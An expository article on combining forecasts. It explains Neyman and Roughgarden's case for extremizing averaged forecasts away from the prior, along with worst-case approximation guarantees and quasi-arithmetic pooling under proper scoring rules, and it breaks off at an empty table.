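# Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts, and the case for extremizing

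## Why the average of several forecasts can be too cautious

Forecast aggregation is the problem of combining several forecasts of the same thing into one. Meteorologists, economists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts all face it, and the most common solution is to take an average. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, start with an example from economics. Someone has to report a single estimate of next year's US GDP growth, knowing that growth has averaged 3% in the past and that three machine learning models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and -1%.

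The average of the three forecasts is 1.33%. Neyman and Roughgarden argue for a number even further from the historical 3%, and they work out when it is safe to move further and by how much. Eric Neyman wrote the paper as a doctoral student at Columbia University with his adviser, the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden. Neyman later joined the Alignment Research Center, where he works on explaining surprising behavior in neural networks, and he writes the blog *Unexpected Values*.

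An expert is any source of a forecast, human or machine, and k is the number of experts. The prior is the estimate all the experts would give before seeing any evidence of their own. In the GDP question, the prior is the historical average of 3%.

### Two ways to take an average

Neyman and Roughgarden's earlier paper, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), describes a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three equally trustworthy weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool, is 35%.

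The main alternative, the logarithmic pool, averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1-p), so the three forecasts become 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 7 to 3. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are about -2.20, -1.10 and 0.85. Their mean is -0.82, which converts back to a probability of about 31%. Taking the geometric mean of the three odds gives the same result. The logarithmic pool is lower than the linear pool here because 10% is much further from 50% on the log-odds scale than 70% is.

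Log-odds are attractive because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is positive ten times as often in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. On the log-odds scale, it adds ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the starting point. A positive result from a second, independent test of the same quality would add another 2.3 and bring the probability to about 9%.

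Suppose two doctors each see a different one of those two results, and both report 1%. The linear and logarithmic pools are both 1%, but anyone who saw both results would say 9%. The logarithmic pool averages the strength of the experts' evidence, but here the evidence should be added.

### A coin that two experts have seen

Another example from the thesis shows that adding is not always right either. A coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and two experts must forecast tomorrow's flip. Before seeing any flips, both would say 1/2. Each then sees a flip come up heads and moves to 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because then two heads have come up. An aggregator who hears only the two forecasts can't tell which happened.

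To get from 2/3 to 3/4, the aggregator has to push the average away from the prior. Forecasters call this extremizing. If x₀ is the prior and x̄ the average, the extremized forecast is

x₀ + d(x̄ - x₀),

where d is the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 leaves the average alone. In the coin example with separate flips, the distance from the prior has to grow from 1/6 to 1/4, so the right factor is 1.5. The same factor would turn the GDP average of 1.33% into 0.5%. Aggregators can apply the formula to log-odds as well as to the forecasts themselves.

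The prior also determines which way to push the average. Many earlier methods moved it toward 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* how this can go wrong. If it rains on 20% of days in a region, an average forecast of 30% means that the experts have, on balance, seen signs of rain. The average should therefore move up, but the earlier methods would move it toward 0 and discard that evidence. Similarly, the 35% forecast for the hurricane should rise if the prior was 5% and fall if it was 50%. A quantity such as GDP growth has no 0 or 1 to move toward, so the prior is the only sensible point to push away from.

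When the experts have seen different flips, the average of their forecasts falls short. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, attribute this to double counting. Every expert's forecast already contains the prior, so an average of several forecasts contains it several times. For this coin, the uniform prior is equivalent to two imaginary flips, one head and one tail, so an expert who has seen one real head reports two heads out of three. Averaging two such reports is equivalent to counting four heads in six flips, four of which are imaginary. The correct calculation includes the imaginary pair only once and gives three heads out of four.

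For k experts who have each seen n flips of their own, the formula that Lichtendahl and colleagues derive comes down to a factor of

d = k(n + 2) / (kn + 2).

Two experts with one flip each need a factor of 1.5, as before, and ten need 2.5. Two experts with a hundred flips each need only 1.01, because each can already estimate the coin's bias almost exactly and the prior hardly matters. So the average forecast may need almost no extremizing even when the experts share no evidence.

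A different coin problem makes the aggregator's task harder. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random, and two experts each see one head and estimate a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw separate flips, the right combined forecast is 4/5, since each head doubles the odds. In Neyman's example, the experts also saw different flips and each reported 2/3, but the right combined forecast was 3/4.

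### Information structures

Neyman and Roughgarden treat such cases together using an information structure, which specifies what each expert may learn, how likely each combination is, and what the true value is in each. For two experts with two possible observations each, it fits in a small table. The table below describes the coin of unknown bias when the experts see different flips. Each cell gives the right forecast for someone who knows both flips and, in brackets, how often that combination comes up.

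| | Expert 2 sees heads | Expert 2 sees tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1 sees heads** | 3/4 (1/3 of the time) | 1/2 (1/6 of the time) |
| **Expert 1 sees tails** | 1/2 (1/6 of the time) | 1/4 (1/3 of the time) |

Expert 1 knows only the row, and expert 2 knows only the column. If expert 1 sees heads, he averages the entries in the top row, weighted by their probabilities given heads, and gets 2/3. If both experts see the same flip, the two mixed cells never occur. The other two cells each occur half the time, and their entries become 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails.

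The aggregator sees only the two reports, not the table or the cell. Sometimes the reports carry no information about the answer. In what Neyman and Roughgarden call the XOR information structure, after the logical operation "exclusive or", each expert receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and the quantity to forecast is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The four possible pairs of bits are equally likely. Whichever bit an expert holds, the other bit is as likely to match it as not, so both experts always report 1/2. Someone with both bits would know the answer, but an aggregator who sees only the reports can do no better than forecast 1/2.

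Milder versions of XOR cause trouble too. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar note that raising two diagonally opposite cells of a table and lowering the other two by the same amount leaves both experts' forecasts unchanged. For example, suppose four equally likely cells have right answers of 0.8 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.2 in the bottom row. An expert with favorable evidence reports 0.65, and if both do, the right answer is 0.8. Adding 0.2 to the first and last cells and subtracting it from the others leaves the reports at 0.65 but raises the right answer to 1. Shifting the original cells the other way lowers it to 0.6, which is closer to the prior of 1/2 than the average of the reports is. Two reports of 0.65 are therefore compatible with any answer from 0.6 to 1, even though the experts' observations are independent in every version. A rule can guarantee an improvement only if some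 information structures are excluded.

### The case for extremizing before 2022

Forecasting researchers were extremizing long before Neyman and Roughgarden wrote about it, and they had explanations for why it worked. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two of these explanations.

One reason is that probabilities are bounded, which makes random errors lopsided. An expert who ought to say 95% can err upward by at most five points but can err downward by much more. Across many experts, such errors pull the mean toward 50%. They don't shift the median, and arguably don't shift the mean of the log-odds either. The other reason is that sensible experts allow for what they do not know, so each gives a forecast closer to ignorance than the whole group's evidence would justify. This makes the mean, the median and the mean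 log-odds all too cautious. Baron and colleagues argue that if every forecaster said 0.6 based on different information, a person who knew all of it "would have a right to much higher confidence".

Only the argument from missing information applies to the coin, where the experts make no mistakes, and to GDP growth, which has no upper or lower bound to limit the errors. The two effects can also bias the average in opposite directions. If the base rate is 20% and the average forecast is 30%, random error would have pushed the average up toward 50%, while the experts' caution would have kept it near 20%, so correcting for one would make the other worse.

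Satopää and Ungar prove a formal version of the argument from missing information. They assume that every expert is well calibrated, meaning that the true value averages 2% over the occasions when the expert says 2%, and likewise for any other forecast. The more such an expert knows, the more their forecasts vary from question to question. An expert who knows nothing always repeats the prior, while one who knows everything always reports the truth. The best combination of several forecasts draws on at least as much information as the best-informed expert has, so it must vary at least as much as that expert's forecasts. But a weighted average can never vary more than the most variable forecast in it. It is therefore too close to the prior, unless one expert knows everything useful that the others report and gets all the weight.

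The coin example with separate flips shows this. Each expert's forecast is 2/3 or 1/3, with a variance of 1/36. The average of the two has a variance of 1/54, and the correct combined forecast has a variance of 1/24. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) proves that if experts use their information accurately, any rule whose result always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts wastes information in practice. This applies to the median as well as the mean.

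The theorem shows that the average is too cautious, but not by how much. Satopää and Ungar fit the factor to past questions with known answers, choosing the value that minimizes squared error. On simulated forecasts from five experts with no information in common, the fitted factor was 5.0, which in effect adds up the experts' departures from the prior. The mean squared error fell from 0.72 for the plain average to 0.20. When the experts shared most of their information, the fitted factor was only 1.3 and the error fell from 0.83 to 0.78. No single factor can reproduce the ideal combination in that case, which adds the forecasts of four experts, subtracts three times that of the fifth, who knew only what everyone knew, and would have reduced the error to 0.68.

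Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar try to calculate the factor from the overlap itself. In their model the world contains a great many small pieces of evidence for and against an event, the event happens if the total is positive, and each expert sees the sum of some of the pieces. The pieces follow a normal distribution and the prior is 1/2. Suppose that every expert sees a share δ of all the evidence, and that any two experts have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. On a scale closely related to log-odds, the right factor is then

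d = γ√((1 - δ)/(1 - γδ)), with γ = k/(1 + (k - 1)λ).

For five experts who each see a tenth of the evidence, this gives an extremizing factor of 6.7 with no overlap, 1.7 when they share half of what they see, and 1 when they all see the same things. Satopää and colleagues use this to explain a finding from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of people forecast international events. The average forecast of a team of its best performers often needed little or no extremizing, because those forecasters knew a lot and worked together, so their information overlapped heavily.

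When the experts' information overlaps, the opposite correction can be appropriate. Lichtendahl and colleagues find cases in which the aggregator should move the average back toward the prior, especially when the experts share information that the aggregator lacks.

The person with three GDP forecasts doesn't have what all these methods need. Fitting a factor requires a record of similar questions with known answers, and calculating one requires a model of how the evidence arises. In the coin examples, the same pair of reports leads to different answers under different models. Satopää and colleagues can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts alone, but only by assuming the normal distribution and treating all experts as interchangeable. Neyman and Roughgarden consider how much to extremize when the overlap is unknown and there is no good reason to prefer one model of it. They derive a factor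 that depends only on the number of experts.

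## What the worst-case theorems prove

Neyman and Roughgarden treat aggregation as a contest between an aggregator, who picks a rule for combining k forecasts into one, and an adversary, who knows the rule and picks the information structure under which it performs worst. The experts are honest and reason perfectly, so each reports the expected value of the quantity given their own evidence. A rule's guarantee is its performance in this worst case.

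Since some questions are harder than others, Neyman and Roughgarden compare the rule with two reference points. One is a person who always reports the prior. The other is a person who knows the information structure and sees all the experts' evidence. The approximation ratio is the rule's improvement over the prior divided by the fully informed person's improvement:

approximation ratio = (E_prior - E_rule) / (E_prior - E_all),

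where each E is an expected squared error. A ratio of 1 means that the rule loses nothing, and a ratio of 0 means that it is no better than the prior.

If a rule always covers a fraction f of the correct distance from the prior, its ratio is 1 - (1 - f)². In the coin example with separate flips, the average moves by 1/6 when it should move by 1/4, so f is 2/3 and the ratio is 8/9. The formula also holds when f is above 1, meaning the rule overshoots.

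### Why diminishing returns are not enough

An adversary with a free choice can pick the XOR structure, where every rule has a ratio of 0 or less. The obvious way to exclude it is to require diminishing returns. Write v(A) for the improvement over the prior of someone who knows the evidence of a group A of experts. An information structure satisfies weak substitutes if, whenever A is part of a larger group B, adding another expert i improves A's estimate at least as much as B's:

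v(A + i) - v(A) ≥ v(B + i) - v(B).

XOR violates this, because one bit is worth nothing alone and everything to someone who has the other.

Under weak substitutes, an aggregator who follows a randomly chosen expert achieves a ratio of at least 1/k. If the experts' evidence is revealed one expert at a time, each expert's evidence adds at most what it would be worth alone, and these additions sum to v(all). So v(1) + ... + v(k) is at least v(all), and the average expert is worth at least v(all)/k.

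Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other rule can guarantee more. Their proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into k shares so that any r of them reveal it and any r - 1 reveal nothing. The secret is the quantity to forecast, and it is equally likely to be 1 or -1. The threshold r is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to k, and everyone learns its value. Each expert then receives one share.

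Any group of *a* experts can work out the secret if *r* is at most *a*, which happens *a*/*k* of the time. Each new member therefore adds the same amount to any group, so weak substitutes holds. But when *r* is above 1, no expert alone knows anything, so they all report 0. The aggregator learns the secret only when *r* is 1, so no rule has a ratio above 1/*k*. With two experts, both are told the answer half the time and get an XOR problem the other half.

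### Projective substitutes

Weak substitutes has an equivalent form in terms of prediction. When expert i reveals their evidence to a group and to a larger group that contains it, the smaller group must get no worse at predicting the larger group's estimate. Neyman and Roughgarden's stronger condition, projective substitutes, requires the same of any two groups, whether or not one contains the other. If Y_B is group B's estimate and Y_B→A is group A's best prediction of it, then for all A, B and i,

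E[(Y_B - Y_B→A)²] ≥ E[(Y_B+i - Y_B+i→A+i)²].

For two experts, this means that expert 1 must predict the pair's joint estimate at least as well as she predicts expert 2's forecast. The coin with separate flips passes, because her mean squared error is about 0.014 for the joint estimate and about 0.025 for expert 2's forecast. XOR and secret sharing both fail, because expert 1 knows that expert 2 will report 1/2 but has no idea what the joint estimate would be.

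The condition still allows many kinds of overlap in the experts' evidence. Neyman proves in his thesis that it holds whenever the quantity is a sum of independent pieces of evidence, however those pieces are distributed among the experts. Group A's error in predicting group B's estimate then comes from the pieces that someone in B knows and nobody in A knows. Revealing another expert's evidence to both groups can remove some of these pieces but never add any.

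Independent evidence does not always satisfy the condition. In the earlier example, 0.1% of people have a disease. Suppose the test detects every case and gives a false positive 10% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of disease to only 1%, but two raise it to 9%. The second test reduces expected squared error about nine times as much as the first. Even the weak substitutes condition fails, so the guarantees below don't cover the two doctors who each saw one result.

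### Averaging when the prior is unknown

Under projective substitutes, the plain average guarantees a ratio of about 1.866/k for large k, nearly twice the guarantee for a random expert. The proof starts from an identity: the squared error of an average equals the experts' mean squared error minus a term that measures how much they disagree,

(1/k²) × the sum of (yᵢ - yⱼ)² over all pairs of forecasts.

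For the three GDP forecasts, this term is 3.39, so the average's squared error will be 3.39 lower than the mean of the three forecasts' squared errors, whatever growth turns out to be.

Averaging helps a lot if the experts tend to disagree. If they tend to agree, expert 1 can predict expert 2's forecast well by guessing that it equals his own. The projective substitutes condition then implies that he can predict the pair's joint estimate at least as well, so expert 2's evidence would teach him little. By the weak substitutes condition, the evidence of all the other experts together adds no more than the sum of what each would add separately. Expert 1's forecast must therefore already be fairly accurate compared with the prior. The proof finds the worst mixture of these two cases.

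No rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 2/k - 1/k². To prove this, Neyman and Roughgarden have each of k experts see an independent number from a normal distribution with mean μ and forecast the sum of all k numbers. The experts know μ, but the aggregator doesn't. Each expert reports their own number plus (k - 1)μ, the expected sum of the numbers they can't see. An aggregator who knew μ could recover the exact sum, but one who doesn't can't tell whether high reports mean that μ is high or that the experts happened to see high numbers. The aggregator's best response is to average the reports, although the average moves only 1/k of the correct distance from the prior.

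### Extremizing when the prior is known

An aggregator who knows the prior could solve that last problem perfectly by extremizing by a factor of k. But the adversary could instead give every expert the same evidence, in which case the average is already right. Neyman and Roughgarden's compromise is to extremize the average by a factor of

d = k(√(3k² - 3k + 1) - 2) / (k² - k - 1).

The factor d is 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts k grows. The guarantee is about 2.598/k for large k, which is higher than any rule can achieve without the prior.

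The three GDP forecasts average 1.33%, which is 1.67 points below the prior of 3%. Multiplying that distance by 1.42 gives a forecast of about 0.64%.

In the coin example, extremizing turns two reports of 2/3 into 0.715. The right answer is 3/4 if the experts saw different flips and 2/3 if they saw the same one, so 0.715 is wrong either way. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) notes that the output of a robust rule need not be a belief that any Bayesian would hold. But extremizing raises the lower of the two ratios. The average has a ratio of 0.89 with different flips and 1 with the same flip, while the extremized forecast's ratios are 0.98 and 0.92.

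The table compares the guarantees with the best known ceilings, ratios that no rule can guarantee to exceed. The guarantee for the random expert requires only weak substitutes, while the results in the other columns require projective substitutes.

| Experts (k) | Random expert | Average | Ceiling without prior | Factor d | Extremized average | Ceiling with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 1.29 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
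| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 1.42 | 0.596 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.360 | 1.53 | 0.412 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.265 | 1.58 | 0.314 | 0.438 |

### Whether the rule is optimal

For two experts, no rule does better in the worst case. Neyman and Roughgarden construct two information structures in which the prior is 0, each expert reports 1 or -1, and each pair of reports is as likely in one structure as in the other. When both experts report 1, the right answer is below 1.29 in one structure and above it by the same amount in the other. When they disagree, the right answer is positive in one and negative in the other, again by the same amount. An aggregator who can't tell the structures apart can do no better than follow the rule, which answers 1.29 when both experts report 1 and 0 when they disagree.

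For three or more experts, there is a gap between the guarantee and the ceiling. The ceiling comes from an information structure in Neyman's thesis, in which each of k experts sees one private piece of evidence and one piece that they all share. The k + 1 pieces are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and the quantity to forecast is their sum. Adding the forecasts counts the shared piece k times, while averaging them gives each private piece only 1/k of its proper weight. The best response is to extremize the average by a factor of 2k/(k + 1), which achieves a ratio of 4k/(k + 1)². An aggregator who sees only the forecasts can't do better, even with complete knowledge of the information structure.

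For large k the ceiling is about 4/k, so the rule guarantees about 65% of it. Both numbers are small. With 100 experts, the guarantee is 0.026 and the ceiling is 0.039. They shrink as experts are added because the fully informed person gains from every new piece of private evidence, while the forecasts convey less and less of the total, not because consulting more experts makes the forecast worse.

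It isn't clear whether a better rule or a better proof would close the gap between the rule's proven guarantee and the upper bound. On the information structure used to prove the upper bound, the rule achieves a ratio of 0.748 for three experts, where the highest possible is 0.750.

The theorems don't prove that 1.73 is the best factor for this contest, though Neyman called it "optimal" in an online discussion of the paper. For two experts, the optimal factor is 1.29. Using 1.73 would be a mistake, because if both experts had the same evidence, the ratio would be 0.46, below even the 0.5 guaranteed by picking an expert at random. For larger groups, the formula gives the factor with the best guarantee this method of proof can establish. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether a rule that doesn't multiply by a fixed factor could do better.

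Neyman suspects that one could. In the same discussion, he suggested extremizing less when the forecasts are close together, because close agreement is a sign that the experts share information. This might improve the guarantee for larger groups, but it can't for two experts, since the ceiling of 0.760 applies to every rule.

A smaller factor also makes practical sense when the experts probably share most of their evidence. If ten experts all know the same things, their average is exactly right, and extremizing by 1.62 lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.61. This loss doesn't affect the worst-case guarantee for ten experts, because 0.61 is still far above the guaranteed 0.23.

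### Other assumptions and benchmarks

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) introduced the contest against an adversary in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*. They study yes-or-no events and measure a rule's regret, its expected squared error minus that of the fully informed person. Always forecasting 1/2 keeps regret to at most 1/4, and because of XOR no rule can guarantee less without restrictions on the information structure. Errors about GDP growth have no such limit, so Neyman and Roughgarden need a ratio instead.

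Arieli and colleagues find much better guarantees for two experts in two special cases. In the first, one expert knows everything the other does and possibly more, but the aggregator doesn't know which expert that is. The plain average can have a regret of 0.0625. A rule that gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 1 reduces this to 0.0225, the lowest possible.

In the second case, the experts' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, so the prior and the two forecasts determine the right answer. An aggregator who doesn't know the prior can use the average forecast in its place, with a regret of at most 0.0260. For forecasts of 60% and 80%, this gives 72%, whereas knowing that the prior was 50% would give 86%. Adding more such experts doesn't make up for not knowing the prior, because the lowest regret that a rule can guarantee without it rises toward 1/4 as their number grows.

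Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, nearly close the remaining gap in the second case with a rule that combines forecasts on the log-odds scale. Its regret is just under 0.0226, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. They also consider the harder problem where evidence bears on the outcome only indirectly, as when atmospheric measurements show whether rain is more or less likely but could never settle whether it will fall. In that case their rule's regret is 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234.

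Two other 2026 papers show that the best rule depends heavily on what the experts report and what the aggregator knows about them. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, assume only weak substitutes, an unknown prior and an outcome within a known range. If the experts report expected values, the simple average has the lowest worst-case regret. If they report medians, the best rule gives a weight of 1/k to the average of the medians and the remaining weight to the midpoint of the range. When the prior is at the midpoint, this is the opposite of extremizing. A median can leave out a lot of information. For a yes-or-no event, an expert who puts the probability at 60% and one who puts it at 90% both report a median of 1.

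*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) assumes only that the experts are calibrated. It compares an aggregator with the best result that can be guaranteed from calibration and the observed pattern of forecasts, a less demanding benchmark than a fully informed person. In the paper's example, one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on the first two thirds of the days and 2/3 on the rest. Another gives 2/3 on the first third and 1/3 afterward. If both are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days when they disagree and never when both say 1/3. Extremizing the average forecast by a factor of 4 away from the overall frequency of 4/9 gives exactly these answers. The factor of 1.29 would be far too small, because these forecasts violate weak substitutes.

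The aggregator can also ask the experts for more than their forecasts. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Neyman coauthored, returns to the structure with one shared piece of evidence and has the aggregator ask expert 1 to predict expert 2's forecast. Expert 1 knows nothing about expert 2's private piece, so the answer is the shared piece. The aggregator can subtract it from every forecast, add up the private pieces that remain and recover the exact quantity. This raises the ratio from less than 4/k to 1.

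Frongillo and colleagues show that k well-chosen questions are enough to recover everything for any quantity that is a sum of independent pieces. With only q questions, the best possible guarantee is q/k. The method requires experts who understand what the others are likely to know, and it doesn't work in every setting. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) show in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* that when two experts give only yes-or-no recommendations and the information structure is unrestricted, asking each to predict the other's recommendation does not improve the worst case.

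## From quantities to probabilities: scoring rules and log-odds

The extremizing theorems concern quantities such as GDP growth, but many forecasts are probabilities. An aggregator can average probabilities directly, which gave 35% for the hurricane, or convert them to log-odds first, which gave 31%. In the paper that introduced that example, Neyman and Roughgarden argue that the choice should depend on how one scores the forecasts.

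### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and her payment equals the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports 70%, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she claims to be certain of rain, it is 0.70. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive to exaggerate by giving honest reports the best expected score.

The quadratic rule, equivalent to the Brier score, gives a score of 1 minus twice the squared error. The forecaster who said 70% gets 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is -0.36 if it rains and -1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0 and 1. If an event happens, the quadratic rule scores a forecaster who gave it 0.1% only 0.04 lower than one who gave it 1%,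 but the logarithmic rule scores her 2.3 lower.

Let G(p) be the score that a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting p. For a proper rule, the graph of G curves upward. Draw the tangent at p. Its height at 1 is her score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is her score if it doesn't. Its slope, g(p), is therefore the first score minus the second, or how much her score depends on the outcome. This slope is 4p - 2 for the quadratic rule and the log-odds of p for the logarithmic rule.

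### Averaging on the scoring rule's scale

Quasi-arithmetic (QA) pooling averages these slopes. The combined forecast x* is the one that satisfies

g(x*) = w₁g(x₁) + ... + wₖg(xₖ),

where the weights add up to 1 and reflect how much the aggregator trusts each expert. The quadratic rule's slope is a straight-line function of p, so its QA pool is the linear pool. The logarithmic rule's QA pool is the logarithmic pool.

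Neyman and Roughgarden justify this with a story about subcontracting. The meteorologist is paid according to a proper scoring rule. She consults three experts and pays each a third of what their forecast would earn under the same rule. Her profit is her own score minus the experts' average score, and she wants the highest profit she can guarantee whether or not the hurricane hits. The QA pool is the only forecast that achieves this. The table shows her profit under the logarithmic rule.

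| | Hurricane hits | Hurricane misses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average score | -1.349 | -0.532 |
| Score of the logarithmic pool (31%) | -1.182 | -0.366 |
| **Profit from the logarithmic pool** | **0.166** | **0.166** |
| Profit from the linear pool (35%) | 0.299 | 0.102 |

The tangents explain why the profit is the same in both cases. The average of the experts' three tangents is a line below the curve G, and its slope is the average of their slopes. The meteorologist's own scores lie on the tangent she picks. If she picks the one with the same slope as the experts' average line, it is above that line by the same amount at both ends. No other forecast can score as well as x* in both outcomes, since a forecaster who believed x* would then lose nothing by reporting the other forecast, and the rule would not be proper.

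Under the quadratic rule, the linear pool is the one with the constant profit, and that profit comes from the same disagreement term that makes averaging reduce squared error. A pool that doesn't match the scoring rule can do worse than a randomly chosen expert does on average. For example, if two experts say 10% and 50% and the event happens, their average squared error is 0.53, while the logarithmic pool gives 25% and has a squared error of 0.56.

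The guarantee needs no assumptions about the experts' information, but it only compares the pool's score with the experts' average score, not with the score someone could achieve using all their evidence. If all three experts say 10%, the best guaranteed profit is zero, and the meteorologist gets it by saying 10% too.

Neyman wrote in an online discussion that the logarithmic pool tends to do better in practice than the linear pool, whether forecasts are judged by the Brier score or the logarithmic score. He thinks the choice of score and the choice of pool should both reflect whether the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. If one expert says 50% and another says 1%, the logarithmic pool is 9%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, it falls to 1%. The linear pool is about 25% in both cases.

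With more than two outcomes, the difference between the linear and logarithmic pools can be large. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert has checked under the first bed and another under the second. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 95%.

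Neyman and Roughgarden also show how to learn the weights from experience. For any given forecasts and outcome, the QA pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so averaging two sets of weights gives a score at least as good as the average of their scores. An aggregator can therefore adjust the weights slightly after each question, in the direction that would have improved the score. The aggregator's total shortfall against the best fixed weights then grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, even if an adversary chooses the forecasts and outcomes. The proof requires bounded scores, which excludes the logarithmic rule. A later chapter of Neyman's thesis covers that rule for calibrated experts.

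Another result characterizes QA pooling by six axioms. For yes-or-no events, QA pools are the only methods for which:

- the order of the forecasts doesn't matter;
- their grouping doesn't matter;
- the weight of a combined forecast is the sum of the original weights;
- the result changes continuously with the weights;
- shifting weight toward the higher of two forecasts raises the result;
- pooling equal forecasts returns the same forecast.

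The last axiom rules out extremizing. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that this may be undesirable when experts reach the same small probability from different evidence.

### Extremizing on the log-odds scale

QA pooling tells the aggregator which scale to average on. How far to move from the prior is a separate question, which arises on every scale. The generalized logarithmic pool in Neyman's thesis combines the two choices. If ℓ(x) is the log-odds of x and x₀ is the prior, the pool is the forecast x* with

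ℓ(x*) = ℓ(x₀) + w₁(ℓ(x₁) - ℓ(x₀)) + ... + wₖ(ℓ(xₖ) - ℓ(x₀)).

When the weights add up to 1, the prior cancels out and the formula is the ordinary logarithmic pool. When each weight is d/k, it extremizes the average log-odds by a factor of d.

If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, the right weight for each expert is exactly 1. By Bayes' rule, expert i's evidence Eᵢ changes the log-odds by

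ℓ(xᵢ) - ℓ(x₀) = ln(P(Eᵢ if the event happens) / P(Eᵢ if it doesn't)).

Independence means that the probability of all the evidence together is the product of the separate probabilities, whether or not the event happens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the correct forecast adds every expert's change to the prior. This extremizes by a factor of k. For the two doctors with one positive test each, it gives the correct 9%.

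The coin of unknown bias doesn't meet this condition, because its flips are independent given the bias but not given the result of tomorrow's flip. Adding the log-odds of two reports of 2/3 gives 80%, but the right answer is 75%. The extremizing factor that gives 75% is 1.58 on log-odds and 1.5 on probabilities, so a factor derived for one scale may be wrong for the other.

Neyman also gives a case where the evidence is correlated. Each expert sees a number from a normal distribution whose mean is positive if the event happens and equally far below zero if it doesn't. The best forecast is then a generalized logarithmic pool, with weights that depend on the correlations. If the experts are interchangeable and any two of their numbers have a correlation of ρ given the outcome, his formula reduces to

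d = k / (1 + (k - 1)ρ).

For two experts, the right extremizing factor falls from 2 to 1 as the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 1, and it equals the worst-case factor of 1.29 when ρ is 0.55. For large groups, the right factor is √3 when ρ is 0.58.

The blog post *Extremizing with the logistic model* assumes instead that the experts' average log-odds tend to be only a fraction λ of what the available information supports, so the aggregator should divide the average by λ. Setting λ to 0.58 again gives a factor of about √3, but λ could be any number between 0 and 1.

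### What the theorem covers

The 2022 theorem's guarantee also holds for extremized probabilities whenever the experts' evidence satisfies projective substitutes. This is because a yes-or-no event can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of that quantity is the event's probability, and the squared error of a forecast is its Brier score.

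The rule can produce impossible forecasts. With a prior of 30% and two forecasts of 95%, it gives 114%. For large groups with the same prior, where the factor is close to √3, any average above about 70% becomes a forecast of more than 100%, and any average below about 13% becomes negative. Capping the forecast at 0% and 100% preserves the guarantee, since it only moves the forecast closer to the outcome. But a forecast of 100% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if the event doesn't happen.

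In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla (2021) avoids this by applying the same factor to log-odds. Two forecasts of 95% with a prior of 30% then combine to give 98%. Sevilla tentatively recommends extremizing away from even odds by default, which means assuming a prior of 50%. He more hesitantly suggests using the base rate as the prior, but only where that rate has been fairly stable.

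The theorem doesn't cover this version because it requires each expert to report the expected value of the quantity in question, and an expert's log-odds aren't the expected value of any quantity the theorem could use. The outcome itself has log-odds of plus or minus infinity. The fully informed person's log-odds don't work either. In the coin example with separate flips, an expert who has seen heads has log-odds of 0.69. She gives a 2/3 chance that the other flip was also heads, in which case the fully informed log-odds are 1.10, and otherwise they are 0. Their expected value is 0.73, not 0.69.

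Sevilla acknowledges that he assumes the condition carries over. As the example of the two medical tests showed, the original condition can fail even when the evidence is independent given the outcome, which is the case where adding log-odds is exactly right.

### Two rain forecasts

On his blog, *Unexpected Values*, Neyman explains the extremizing rule with a probability rather than a quantity. In his example, it rains on 30% of days, and two calibrated websites give a 60% and a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. If one website knows everything the other does, the better-informed website's forecast is the right answer. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the right answer is 89%. The extremizing factor for two experts, 1.29, gives a forecast in between.

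| Method | Chance of rain |
|---|---|
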